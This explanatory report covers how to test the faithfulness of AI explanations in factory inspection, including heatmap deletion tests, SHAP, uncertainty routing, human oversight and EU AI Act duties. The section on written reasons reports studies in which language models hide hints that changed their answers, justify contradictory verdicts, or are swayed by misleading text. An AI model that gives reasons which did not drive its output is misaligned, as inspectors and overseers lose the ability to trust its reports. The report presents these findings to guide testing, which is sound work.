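The top-left cell gets the strongest colour. The two bottom cells look equally blank, although one had no effect on the score and the other counted against a defect. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because such regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. As a result, an inspector sees the evidence for passing the part only if the software draws a second map for the class "good".

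Grad-CAM heatmaps are also coarse. The last layer of VGG, a standard network, has a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, however sharp the photograph is. If the photograph shows 7 centimetres of circuit board, each cell covers a 5-millimetre square that may hold several joints. Stretching the grid to the size of the photograph smooths its edges, which makes the heatmap look more precise than it is.

### Dividing a warning between two sensors

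SHAP uses Shapley values, which in game theory are each player's fair share of a team's winnings. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. The features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

Suppose a model estimates a pump's risk of failure from its vibration and temperature. The average estimate is 10%. For this pump, the estimate is 30% with only the vibration reading, 20% with only the temperature, and 70% with both. How much each sensor adds depends on which one comes first, so the Shapley value averages each sensor's contribution over both orders.

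| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Temperature first | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 25 |

The shares, 35 and 25 percentage points, add up to the 60-point increase from 10% to 70%. Half of that increase appears only when both readings are high, and the method splits that half equally between the two readings.

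A technician could easily misread "Vibration: +35" as meaning that the estimate would fall by 35 points if the vibration returned to normal. It would actually fall by 50, from 70% to 20%, because the joint effect would disappear too. A technician who wants to know how a repair would change the estimate needs a counterfactual.

The calculation also requires running the model without some of its sensors. Most models can't do this, so the software fills in the missing readings with values such as zero, the average or readings from past records. Twenty sensors have more than a million possible combinations of present and missing readings, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. Both shortcuts can make the shares less faithful to the model.

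### Deletion and insertion curves

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should quickly lower the model's score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two tests. In the deletion test, software removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. The insertion test starts with an empty or heavily blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. Each test plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed or added, and the score is the area under that curve, so a good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

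In an invented example, a model gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a defect. Engineers compare two heatmaps by deleting 20% of the image at a time.

| Share deleted | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.215 |
| Heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.645 |

The area under the curve is the step size multiplied by the sum of the four middle values and the average of the first and last. For heatmap A, this is 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.215. If the insertion curve for the same heatmap has the values 0.05, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, the area under it is 0.725.

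Heatmap A clearly found something the model depends on, while heatmap B ranked the decisive region near the bottom. Interpreting either score requires a third curve, for which the software deletes pixels in random order. If random deletion scores 0.50, heatmap B ranks the pixels worse than a random order does.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp heatmaps do better on the deletion test, while spread-out heatmaps do better on the insertion test because they add more secondary information early on. It prefers deletion because that test starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image very different from what the model normally receives.

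Deleting pixels also means replacing them, and the replacement can affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon, so they used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### An audit of wafer-map heatmaps

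Jia, Zhao and Li applied these tests to chip manufacturing in their May 2026 audit, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. A wafer is a disc of silicon that carries many chips, and a wafer map records which of them failed. Failures may form a ring, a scratch or a central cluster. The public dataset WM-811K contains 811,457 wafer maps, and people have labelled 172,950 of them with one of nine classes, including "none". The researchers kept all wafers from the same production lot in the same part of the data, so that models could not score well just by recognising which lot a wafer came from.

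They trained four families of model, three times each. ResNet18 (with an added attention module) and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers, which divide the image into patches and use "attention" weights to control how information passes between patches. ViT-Tiny connects every patch with every other, while Swin-Tiny connects patches within small windows and keeps a spatial grid, so Grad-CAM works on Swin-Tiny as it does on the convolutional networks. The researchers used Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, which multiplies the attention weights across all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed.

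They also tested every model with RISE, the explanation method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the two tests. RISE doesn't need access to a model's internals. It hides random parts of the image many times, 4,000 in this case, and rates pixels as more important if they tend to be visible when the model's score is high.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Own explanation, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Own explanation, pixels blurred |
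|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny (Attention Rollout) | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny (Grad-CAM) | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 (Grad-CAM) | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 (Grad-CAM) | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The last three columns are deletion scores, so lower is better. The accuracies and the first deletion scores are averages over three training runs, covering 594 test maps per family. The RISE and blurred scores come from one run and 198 maps.

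When pixels were set to zero, the least accurate model's own explanation was by far the most faithful. Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the two convolutional networks. In the run comparing it with random deletion, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on ResNet18 and 0.544 on DenseNet121, while random deletion scored 0.498 and 0.508. The heatmaps were smooth and could look sensible when laid over a wafer, but viewed alone, the ResNet18 maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes.

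RISE scored close to 0.1 on every model, so all four models depended on pixels that a better method could find. The fault therefore lay mostly with the explanation methods, not the models. RISE has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its maps by darkening pixels to zero, and the test scores maps in the same way. It also needs 4,000 model runs per image, which makes it better suited to checking other heatmaps offline than to use at a busy inspection station.

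When the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ranking reversed. The two convolutional networks moved ahead of the two transformers, and ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Zero stands for the background on a wafer map, so setting pixels to zero removes the failed chips. Blurring mixes them with their neighbours and may leave enough of a compact cluster for the model to recognise. This penalises a heatmap that marks the cluster precisely, for the reason Petsiuk and colleagues gave in 2018. Setting pixels to zero is not neutral either, since it creates holes that no real wafer map contains.

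The audit's results also did not hold on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs. RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938 there, and did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that used Grad-CAM. When each model was paired with its own explanation method, ResNet18 with Grad-CAM scored best and ViT-Tiny scored worst. The researchers used only one training run and models pretrained on everyday photographs, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

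Nobody can therefore certify a heatmap method as faithful in general. A certificate covers only one combination of model, explanation method, image type and way of deleting pixels, and it should list all four along with the score for random deletion under the same conditions. A sensible minimum is for the heatmap to beat random deletion with at least two ways of replacing the deleted pixels, one of them realistic for the product, such as a patch copied from a good part. If the heatmap passes with only one, the certifier should find out why before approving it. If it fails with both, workers should not be shown it.

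### Testing explanations of sensor warnings

The same tests work for sensor data. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated engine data from NASA to predict how many more flights, or cycles, a jet engine would last. They ranked each sensor reading at each moment by importance, set the top 20% to zero and measured how much the prediction changed.

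Two of the methods the researchers tested, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, moved the prediction by about 35 cycles on a scale capped at 125. Occlusion blanks out a few readings at a time and records the effect. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank baseline to the real data. Attention weights moved the prediction by only 13 cycles, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because they came from a different network. A simpler reason not to use them for diagnosis is that, as the researchers extracted them, they could show which moments mattered but not which sensor.

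All three kinds of map barely changed when the researchers added 5% noise to the readings, with rank correlations of about 0.98. A stable map can still be unfaithful, as the attention weights were. Retraining the same type of network from a different random start changed the maps much more. The old and new maps correlated at only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. A routine update may therefore change the pattern of highlights a crew has learned to expect, so engineers should repeat the test each time they retrain. Nguyen and colleagues recommend filing the deletion curve and the retraining result with the model's accuracy. They write that a heatmap is not a diagnosis if deletion hardly changes the prediction.

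A test called faithfulness correlation suits SHAP and similar methods better. As defined in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the test replaces random groups of readings with baseline values and compares each drop in the output with the sum of that group's attributions. If the attributions are faithful, groups with larger sums should cause larger drops. In the pump example, replacing both readings should lower the estimate by 60 points.

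The choice of replacement matters here as much as it does for images. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) reports the correlation for Shapley explanations of two models that analyse body movement. One model's explanations scored 0.46 when the explanation method replaced missing stretches of time with zeros, 0.82 with average values, and 0.95 with values sampled from the data. For the other, zeros were slightly better than averages, at 0.86 against 0.83. Engineers should compare a few replacements on their own model before choosing one.

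SHAP explanations can also be less faithful when sensor readings are correlated. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP failed a faithfulness check in 6% of cases on a house-price dataset, but in 26% on a wine-quality dataset with eleven correlated chemical measurements. Pump data is more like the wine data, since a pump's load, current and temperature tend to rise together. It may be safer to group such sensors and give each group a single share of the prediction, although this gives the technician less detail.

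### Plausible and faithful explanations

Asking experienced inspectors whether the heatmaps look right cannot replace these tests. Inspectors judge plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks, and cannot see what the model used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A faithful heatmap would colour the road, and a person checking whether the colour fell on the car would mark it wrong. A factory would want to know if its model relied on the background in this way, because a model that recognises defects by the fixture holding the part will fail when the fixture changes.

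Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, compared what is useful to people with what is useful to a network. At the Dresden University of Technology, they used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes. They blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph. They chose this 5% in four separate ways, based on where people had looked, what people had outlined as relevant, and what each of two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, had ranked highest. XRAI divides a photograph into coherent regions before ranking them.

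In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people saw a word, such as "lighthouse", then a segment, and decided whether the two matched. Mismatched words always named the similar class, such as "windmill". The researchers also gave the segments to ResNet-152, the network that the heatmaps explained, and recorded how often the right class was among its top five predictions.

| Source of the visible 5% | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | Network's top-five accuracy, objects |
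|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 6.2% | 35% |
| What people outlined | 4.2% | 9.0% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 50% |

People and the network both recognised objects better from XRAI's segments than from Grad-CAM's, which often showed the base of a lighthouse and left out the top. With indoor scenes, people did badly with XRAI's segments, which tended to show chair seats and dark computer screens, and rated them 4.5 out of 10, against 7.2 for Grad-CAM's. The network recognised no indoor scenes from 5% of the image, but it did best with XRAI's segments once the researchers revealed about 25% or more. A team that chose a heatmap method for indoor scenes by asking people would have rejected the one that better captured what the network could use.

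People's scores and the network's are not on the same scale, because people saw only the 5% segments and had to accept or reject one word, while the network chose from 365 classes. The network was also sensitive to the shape of the visible area. The areas people looked at and the areas they outlined had similar contents and were about equally easy for people, yet the network did far better with the outlined areas, possibly because the gaze segments were scattered blobs. Deletion tests also leave oddly shaped patches, which is another reason to include random deletion.

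The network also recognised objects more often from human outlines than from either explanation of its own outputs, so the heatmap methods had evidently not found the most informative 5% for it. But a human outline that works well as input doesn't explain the network's outputs, because the people who drew it knew nothing about the network.

The wafer audit found a similar split on the MVTec AD photographs. Of the four models' own explanations, ViT-Tiny's overlapped most with the real defects but had the worst deletion score. Inspectors would probably have preferred ViT-Tiny's map, even though it was the least faithful. Once a heatmap has passed the faithfulness tests, inspectors can usefully judge whether the model relies on sensible evidence.

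### Written reasons from language models

Models that take both images and text can inspect a part and explain the verdict in a sentence such as "The upper-right rim is chipped." That sentence can be false, or true but not the reason for the verdict.

False statements are the easier problem. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) turns a written explanation into questions and has a model answer them from the image. Maintenance advice needs a similar check against the plant's own documents. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) warns that general-purpose models write fluent inspection reports with wrong maintenance codes, wrong urgency levels and references to nonexistent procedures.

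To test whether a true statement also drove the verdict, engineers can change the feature it mentions. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this at Mercedes-Benz's North American research centre. Their software identifies each visual feature mentioned in the model's explanation, edits the image to change only that feature, and runs the original question again. The feature scores 1 if the new answer fits the edit and the new explanation mentions the change, and 0 otherwise. For the chipped rim, the software would repair the rim in the photograph, and the model should then pass the bottle.

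On 120 questions about everyday images, the average scores of five models ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test uses another language model as judge, and Gemini's score fell to 0.555 with a different judge. The test can also score a model too low when a part has two defects, because the model would be right to reject the part even after the software had repaired one. Still, the models failed often enough that a plant should not assume a model's stated reason was the real one.

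Another approach is to plant a misleading cue, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested this with cues in text, such as a suggested answer, and cues in images, such as a thicker outline around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering mentioned the cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones. This is a problem for inspection, where the misleading cue could be glare, a fixture or a camera angle.

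The largest of these studies, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), used only text. It tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests by other researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models have changed a great deal since, so a plant has to test the one it intends to use.

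Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A station that shows workers only the final answer would hide most of these acknowledgements. The rates depend on how acknowledgements are counted, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically opposite questions and justifies both answers. An engineer can easily check for this by asking "Is this part defective?" and "Is this part sound?" in separate sessions.

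Showing all of the model's reasoning would not solve the problem, because readers can't tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered in mathematics problems by restarting a model from it many times. In one case, two steps in which the model seemed to check its own work looked equally important, but one had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Steps that made a clear difference were rare, especially on easy problems. If the same is true of inspection, much of the reasoning shown with an obvious scratch may have had no effect on the verdict.

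Inspection models may also learn from explanations written to justify a known answer. *MMR-AD* (2026), a dataset for industrial inspection, includes reasoning texts for training models. According to the paper, a language model wrote these texts after receiving the location and type of each defect, with a red box drawn around it. A model that learns from them may become good at justifying its verdicts without its reasons becoming any more faithful.

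Text that accompanies an image can also override it. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) includes a photograph of a bottle with a chipped rim, which three models correctly called defective. When the researchers added a description denying the chip, two of the three changed their answer. In one of those two, the probability of "defective" fell from 98.8% to 10.7%. This is a single example, but a plant could easily create the same situation by giving the model earlier inspection notes. Engineers should test the model with deliberately wrong notes, and the station should show workers any text the model received.

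### Matching the test to the explanation

| Worker's task | Explanation | Faithfulness test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a visible defect | Heatmap | Deletion and insertion with at least two replacements, compared with random order | Highlights nearly the same region on every item |
| Investigate a machine warning | Feature attributions, such as SHAP | Replace groups of readings and compare the change in output with their attributions; repeat after retraining | Divides credit arbitrarily among sensors that move together |
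| Identify an unfamiliar fault | Similar past cases or a good reference part | Alter the feature that the cases share and see whether the output and the matches change | Matches lighting or background instead of the fault |
| Judge a borderline output | Counterfactual | Enter the changed values and confirm that the output changes | Proposes a change that is impossible in the plant |
| Apply a fixed criterion | Inherently interpretable model | Recalculate the output from the displayed rule | Hides the difficulty in an input that nobody can interpret |
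| Read an inspection report | Written reason | Edit the feature it cites; plant a misleading cue and look for it in the text | Gives a true and fluent reason that did not drive the output |

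## Verification and validation step by step

Even a faithful explanation doesn't show whether the model suits the product on the line, and a worker still needs a procedure for acting on the explanation. Wiggerthale and Reich proposed one called R4VR in *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems* (2024). It divides the checking between the model's developer and its user. In *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), they adapted it to factories and tried it on photographs of steel.

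### The R4VR procedure

The developer and the worker go through the same steps in opposite order.

| Step | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | First: reduces bias and makes the model more robust | Last: compares the output with their own expectation |
| Validation | Second: tries the model on realistic cases with a human expert | Second: examines the output with its explanation and uncertainty |
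| Verification | Last: defines the conditions in which others may use the model | First: confirms that this case meets those conditions |

Suppose a soldering line switches to a new type of circuit board. The worker first checks whether the developer approved the model for that board. If not, the worker ignores the outputs and inspects the boards by hand, however convincing the scores and heatmaps look. If the model is approved, the worker examines each output with its explanation and uncertainty, then compares the output with what they would expect from looking at the joint.

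Starting with approval makes sense because one quick check can cover a whole batch. In the factory version, the worker repeats this check whenever someone changes the inspection settings or the plant starts making a new product. Software can check some of the conditions automatically, such as image size and brightness.

I would be less confident about leaving the worker's own expectation until last.

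A worker who has seen a score of 62 and a coloured joint can no longer judge the joint independently. For doubtful or costly cases, a plant could have the worker judge the joint before the output appears, although this takes longer.

The original framework leaves the final decision on every case to a person, which Wiggerthale and Reich now consider impractical for lines that produce thousands of images a day. In the factory version, outputs that trigger no warning take effect automatically, and workers compare only a sample of them with their own judgement, for example once per shift. Most outputs therefore get no human check, so catching errors depends largely on the warnings.

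Engineers use the names of these steps differently. They verify a system by comparing it with specified requirements, whereas the R4VR developer mostly sets the requirements during verification, by testing the model in different conditions and writing down where it works. The worker's verification is closer to the usual meaning because the worker compares a case with a written limit. In validation, the developer runs a trial that leads to retraining, and the worker checks a single output. "Reliability" usually means how long something works without failing, but here it covers both improving a model and comparing its output with one's own judgement.

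The paper also uses "stringent" in two ways. At first, an explanation is stringent if changing the highlighted features changes the prediction, which is faithfulness. Later, a heatmap is not stringent if it highlights irrelevant structures. This is a matter of plausibility, which is the only one of the two that workers can judge.

### The steel-surface study

Wiggerthale and Reich used photographs of steel surfaces from a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a data-science website. Of the 18,074 images, 12,568 are labelled as showing either no defect or one of four kinds: pitting, crazing, scratches or patches.

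They first simulated data collection on a line that has no model yet. An operator labels a few images, and a support model learns from them and proposes labels for the next batch. The operator corrects these labels, and the model trains again. The researchers repeated this cycle until each of the five classes had 195 images, or 975 in total. Starting with 75 images and retraining after every 50 new ones, a ResNet18 network needed about 460 manual labels and 20 minutes of computing. Its accuracy rose from about 40% to 80%, and the manual labels per round fell from about 30 to between 10 and 15. Starting with 25 images and retraining after every 25 reduced the total to about 440 labels but doubled the computing time.

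The labour saving is smaller than it looks. A model with 80% accuracy gets 10 out of 50 images wrong, so the researchers seem to have counted only the labels that needed correcting. An operator would still have to check the other 40. The simulation also used equal numbers of each class, whereas on a real line someone might have to go through many good sheets to find 195 with crazing, the rarest defect.

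For the inspection system, the researchers trained two networks of different designs, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They trained each on a random half of the training images so that the two would tend to make different mistakes. Averaged over ten runs, EfficientNet-B0 was initially right on about 88% of images and ResNet18 on about 85%.

They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how much the results vary. In an invented example, a network examines two circuit boards five times each and flags a board if the average probability of a defect is at least 50%.

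| | Probability of a defect in five runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | 3%, 2%, 4%, 3%, 3% | 3% | 0.6 points |
| Board B | 10%, 55%, 25%, 60%, 30% | 36% | 19 points |

The network flags neither board, but board B would have crossed the threshold in two of the five runs, so a worker should look at it.

The steel system issued a warning when uncertainty exceeded the "upper fence" of the values for correct predictions, a common cut-off for outliers equal to the third quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. Most correct predictions had an uncertainty close to zero, and most wrong ones had a higher value. But because the fence is calculated only from correct predictions, it limits needless warnings and not missed errors, and some of ResNet18's wrong predictions fell below it.

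The system also issued a warning when the two networks disagreed. In the validation step, it issued 2,921 warnings covering 1,665 different images, roughly a quarter of the test set. About 34% of the flagged images had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers retrained the networks, using artificially altered images and training more on difficult ones, which raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy to about 97% and ResNet18's to about 98%.

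For the verification step, the researchers limited the system to grayscale images of a fixed size, the defect types in the training data, and a range of brightness for each predicted class. In the final test, about 96% of the system's predictions were right. Only six wrong predictions, less than 0.1% of all images, triggered no warning. Four of those six images showed good steel, so by the researchers' count two defective parts, about 0.03%, would have passed inspection.

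This result is hard to judge without knowing how many images triggered a warning, which the researchers report only for the first round. A system that sent every image to a person would have no undetected errors, but it would save no work. The researchers had also already studied the test images to find out why the first models failed. Data from later production would be a harder test, as it was for Pfab and Rothering's false-call filters. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure detects gradual changes in the data only indirectly.

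No factory workers took part, and the system never ran on a production line. The researchers reviewed the images themselves, and the 0.1% figure holds only if someone correctly resolves every warning. With 96% accuracy, the system got about 250 to 300 images wrong, and all but six of these errors triggered a warning. If reviewers missed one in five of the errors with warnings, at least 50 more would go uncorrected.

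### What the heatmaps contributed

The study did not compare the system with and without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations improved the result. It does show what the heatmaps added to the automatic warnings. After the warnings had picked out 1,665 images, the researchers checked the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the rest and found 67 more in which the highlighted area was not on the defect. They do not report how many of these the networks had misclassified, which matters because an odd heatmap with a correct label is a reason to improve the model but not to reject the steel.

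The researchers had to go through several thousand heatmaps to find those 67, which is reasonable during development but not on every shift. They also had to know where each defect was. A worker would have to find the defect first, and would then hardly need the heatmap. If the model passes a defective sheet and the worker hasn't noticed the defect either, the heatmap may look normal.

In the researchers' two examples, both networks' heatmaps highlighted the defect when the output was confident and nothing in particular when it was uncertain. For a worker, the heatmaps for the uncertain output would add little to the uncertainty warning.

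The main improvement came from noticing the bad lighting, mostly in images that the automatic warnings had already flagged. In this study, uncertainty and disagreement between models pointed to most of the difficult cases, and heatmaps helped find a few more.

### How uncertainty decides which outputs a worker sees

At the invented soldering station, the AI flags 293 boards a day and passes 9,707, five of which are defective. With an uncertainty estimate, the plant can also send the most uncertain passed boards to a worker. Checking the most uncertain 2% adds 194 boards a day, or about 16 minutes' work at five seconds per board. If those boards include four of the five missed defects, only one defective board still goes unchecked.

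| Extra boards checked each day | Missed defects among them | Missed defects nobody sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| 194 chosen at random | 0.1 on average | 4.9 on average |
| The 194 most uncertain, if the estimate is good | 4 | 1 |
| The 194 most uncertain, if the model is confident about all five | 0 | 5 |

The benefit also depends on how well the workers recognise defects. If they recognise 80% of the defective boards they see, the extra checks raise the station's detection rate from 76% to about 79%. Helping them recognise 90% would raise it to about 86% without any extra checks. The additional boards are tedious to inspect because only about one in 49 is defective, and a worker could easily start passing them all.

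A plant can send workers a fixed share of boards or every board for which the model's uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. A fixed share makes the workload predictable, but the queue stays the same length even if the model gets worse. With a threshold, a dirty lens might double the queue overnight, which is inconvenient but alerts the plant to the problem.

Another method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how these sets can be used to divide work between people and machines. The system acts on its own when the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses when it contains several, such as "scratches" and "patches". For certain tasks, people decided more accurately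 when they could choose only from the set.

The 99% is an average over all cases, so a system at the soldering station could reach it by labeling every board "good". The plant should therefore require the guarantee separately for defective boards.

Any such method works only if uncertainty is related to error. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured this for language models working on financial documents. When the tools stated no confidence, a reviewer had to check all their output, because there was no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share to be checked fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. With cut-offs chosen in hindsight, the share would have been 40%. A plant should likewise set its threshold on one batch of boards and test it on another.

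In one of Ahuja's tasks, summarising long financial documents, stated confidence was almost useless for separating right statements from wrong ones, with a score of 0.52. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct statement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result may not hold for circuit boards, but an engineer can calculate the same score from a few hundred inspected boards, provided they include enough of the model's errors.

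### When the model is confidently wrong

Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with different units switched off and measures how much its answers vary. It does not show whether the training images included the kind of defect being inspected. Every run relies on what the network learned from those same images, so the network can give the same wrong answer every time.

One of the steel experiments may illustrate this problem. When ResNet18 received only the most relevant 5% of an image's pixels, its uncertainty was about 0.05, the same as for the whole image. It rose to about 0.28 with a quarter of the pixels and then fell again. Wiggerthale and Reich consider this a sign of a reliable model that is certain it cannot identify the image. But the network had to choose one of five steel labels and could not answer "cannot tell", so it labelled a nearly empty picture with little sign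 of doubt. A camera fault could have the same effect, so the station needs a separate check of image quality.

Suppose a new solder paste causes an unfamiliar fault on 20 boards a day at the soldering station, and the model passes them all with high confidence. None of them will be among the most uncertain 2%, so workers will still see 293 flagged boards and 194 uncertain ones, while the number of defective boards that nobody sees rises from one to 21. Checking the most uncertain 4% would double the extra work and probably find none of the new faults. Randomly checking 300 boards a day would work better, finding the new fault about once every day and a half.

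A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. If two models each missed 5% of defects independently, both would miss the same defect only once in 400. But a crack hidden in shadow is hard to detect for any model that uses the same photograph. An electrical test or an X-ray is more likely to reveal the crack because it provides different evidence.

### What workers need besides an explanation

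Sterz and colleagues argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. An explanation helps mainly with knowledge.

Workers need more power than a reject button gives them. If twenty boards in a row have the same fault, the worker must be able to stop the line or quickly reach someone who can. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where nobody acts on the person's decision. Rejecting a board is a pseudo-option if the inspector's supervisor routinely releases rejected boards.

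Workers who check a model's decisions need to know, among other things, what the model was approved for, which errors it tends to make and what will happen after a rejection. Their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. An inspector needs to know what a sound solder joint looks like, but not how a neural network works.

Control over one's actions includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone whose mind wanders because supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull. Workers also need enough time to pay attention. At five seconds each, the 487 boards that now reach them take about 40 minutes a day. If reading a heatmap adds two seconds per board, the plant has to allow another 16 minutes a day, or workers will make up the time by looking less carefully.

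Management partly shapes workers' intentions. Workers who lose a bonus whenever the line stops have a reason to accept doubtful boards. According to the researchers, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. A plant that gives inspectors too little time or authority therefore cannot fairly blame them for missed defects.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act will make some of these conditions compulsory. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A factory that builds its own inspection model can be both. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, describes the main duties:

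- **Article 13:** The provider must supply instructions that enable the deployer to oversee the system.
- **Article 14:** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its outputs, overrule them and stop it. The design must also counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking.
- **Article 26:** The deployer must follow the instructions, assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises.

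These duties concern what people must be able to do, without requiring any specific type of explanation, such as heatmaps. VDE's list of what overseers need does not mention time, although nobody can sensibly overrule an output without enough time to examine it.

A factory system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the product or component must also require assessment by an outside body. A system can also be high-risk if it belongs to one of eight listed areas, which include employment and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm William Fry.

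Ordinary quality inspection will usually be neither. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, states that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component. This exemption does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety.

| Factory system | Likely classification | High-risk requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection for cosmetic defects | Not high-risk | Never, unless its use changes |
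| Gas monitoring in an explosive atmosphere | High-risk if it requires outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Collision detection in a machine | High-risk if it requires outside assessment, with requirements set under machinery law | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Safety component of an electricity supply | High-risk as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that evaluates workers from their inspection records | High-risk under employment | 2 December 2027 |

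The gas and collision examples come from the European Commission's draft guidelines, as reported in datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Inspecting safety components for transport systems may not count as high-risk, although Wiggerthale and Reich write that it "clearly" does. A missed crack in a train's wheel bearing could endanger lives, but the inspection station stays in the factory and is not obviously a component of the train. A plant that makes such parts should get legal advice, and it has good reason to apply the same safeguards either way.

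*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for system design, including transparency and human oversight. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over, so a factory's duty to assign competent people to oversee AI in a machine may have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

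The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers and deployers of all AI systems, including ordinary inspection stations, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The technical standard for oversight is also unfinished. In February 2026, VDE still expected EN 18229-1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging and is marked on its cover as not yet a European Standard. Transparency has moved to part 2 and human oversight to part 3. The German standards institute DIN lists 7 October 2026 as the end of public comment on part 3 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

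The final steps could be quick, because a draft that receives a positive response at this stage can skip the usual formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). For now, a supplier who advertises an inspection system as compliant with EN 18229-1 is referring to a draft that no longer covers human oversight.
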